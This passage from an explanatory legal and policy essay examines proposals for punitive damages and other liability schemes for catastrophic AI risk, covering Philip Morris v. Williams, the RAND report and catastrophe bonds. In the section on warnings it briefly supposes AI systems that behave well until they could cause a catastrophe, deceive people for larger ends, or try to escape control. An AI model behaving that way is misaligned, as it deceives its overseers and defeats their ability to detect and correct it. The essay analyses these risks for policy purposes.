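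*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) rules out most of this argument. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about other smokers in Oregon. The Court held, by five votes to four, that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not parties to the case. It added that the potential harm considered in its earlier decisions was potential harm to the plaintiff. Jurors may still treat danger to others as evidence of how reprehensible the conduct was. Weil's formula starts from the expected harm to everyone, so it appears to do what the Court forbade.

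One of the Court's reasons applies less well to AI, because a developer could fully contest both the probability and the size of a catastrophe, whereas Philip Morris could not show that an absent smoker had known the dangers. A statute announcing the charge in advance would also give fair notice, as Weil hopes, but neither notice nor a fund answers the objection about strangers, because that objection concerns what the defendant is being punished for.

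A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty for endangering the public, payable to the state after a warning incident. Such a penalty would not have to be justified as redress for one plaintiff, though the Constitution separately forbids excessive fines.

### When no warning comes

The scheme depends on smaller harms occurring as warnings before a catastrophe. A system capable of causing a catastrophe might behave well until it could succeed, and its first serious harm would then be the catastrophe itself. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that punitive damages would not work for such risks. He thinks some dangerous systems will reveal themselves earlier, because they have narrow goals, plan only a short way ahead or try to escape control and fail. The cyberattack during the AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 makes this more plausible, although an incident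 that causes no compensable harm would not trigger the charge.

No incident has to occur, as long as developers expect that a dangerous system would probably cause one. But unlikely incidents would require enormous awards. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but his example divides by the harm that occurred, and the two are equal only if the incident was certain. If the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong, a $2 billion award would cost the developer only $200 million on average. The court would have to award $20 billion to make the average cost $2 billion. If the chance was 0.1%, the award would have to be $2 trillion, more than a developer worth $1.75 trillion could pay.

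Large risks cause the same difficulty even when a warning is certain. At $10 million a life, the charge for a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is $80 billion. A developer worth $1.75 trillion could pay that, but not the $80 trillion charge for the 0.1% risk that Ruth's developer imposed on the world. Once the charge exceeds everything a company owns, the company pays nothing extra for making its model more dangerous. Weil's proposal is therefore best suited to small risks of extinction.

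A developer might also prevent the small harms without making a catastrophe less likely. It could train its system not to deceive trial participants without changing whatever leads the system to deceive people for larger ends. Under the formula, reducing the small harms does not reduce the expected punitive damages, because the same total charge is divided among fewer plaintiffs. But if the developer eliminates the small harms entirely, the charge disappears and the danger remains. Weil acknowledges this problem and would rely on the elasticity weighting to limit it, but the weighting has no effect when there are no plaintiffs.

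A developer might find it easier to hide an incident than to prevent it. Ramakrishnan argues that liability already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing what their models do, since the evidence can be used against them. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, also makes it harder for victims of a cyberattack to prove which model the attacker used. Weil's charge would strengthen these incentives, because the trial would cost the developer $2.01 billion instead of $10 million if the participants found out what had happened.

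### Critics and alternatives

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, examines liability under existing law, without Weil's changes. It finds that developers face substantial liability if they cause large-scale harm after neglecting rigorous safety practices. It also finds that liability is likely to vary by state, and that there is considerable uncertainty about how courts would treat harm caused by people who misuse a model. The prospect of liability gives developers a reason to adopt the best safety practices in the industry, but the compensation they can be made to pay is still limited by what they have.

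Ramakrishnan wrote in 2024 that it might be premature to regulate AI by detailed rules, and favoured building on tort law. By 2026 he had concluded that dangerous capabilities were emerging and that regulators or independent experts must be able to check a developer's precautions before anyone is hurt. One reason he gives is that a company facing a ruinous judgment may take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He also suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause, and personal liability for directors in some cases. These measures would discourage developers from hiding warning incidents, and legislatures could combine them with Weil's charge.

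In an economic model of AI products, Chen et al. find that making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can leave society better off. But they also find that when developers can aim their research specifically at reducing extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best outcome, and direct limits on those risks can do better.

Another proposal, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make the leading developers cover the rest if one of them could not pay in full for a disaster. Each would contribute in proportion to how risky it was, judged by factors such as computing power and revenue. Each developer would then have a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. Victims could also collect more money, but only if they, the companies and the courts survived the disaster.

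AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make compulsory. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose their money if a specified disaster occurred. The developer would start paying for the risk before any incident, so the scheme would not need a smaller harm to occur first. But investors would demand no extra payment for the risk of extinction, because none of them would survive to bear the loss.
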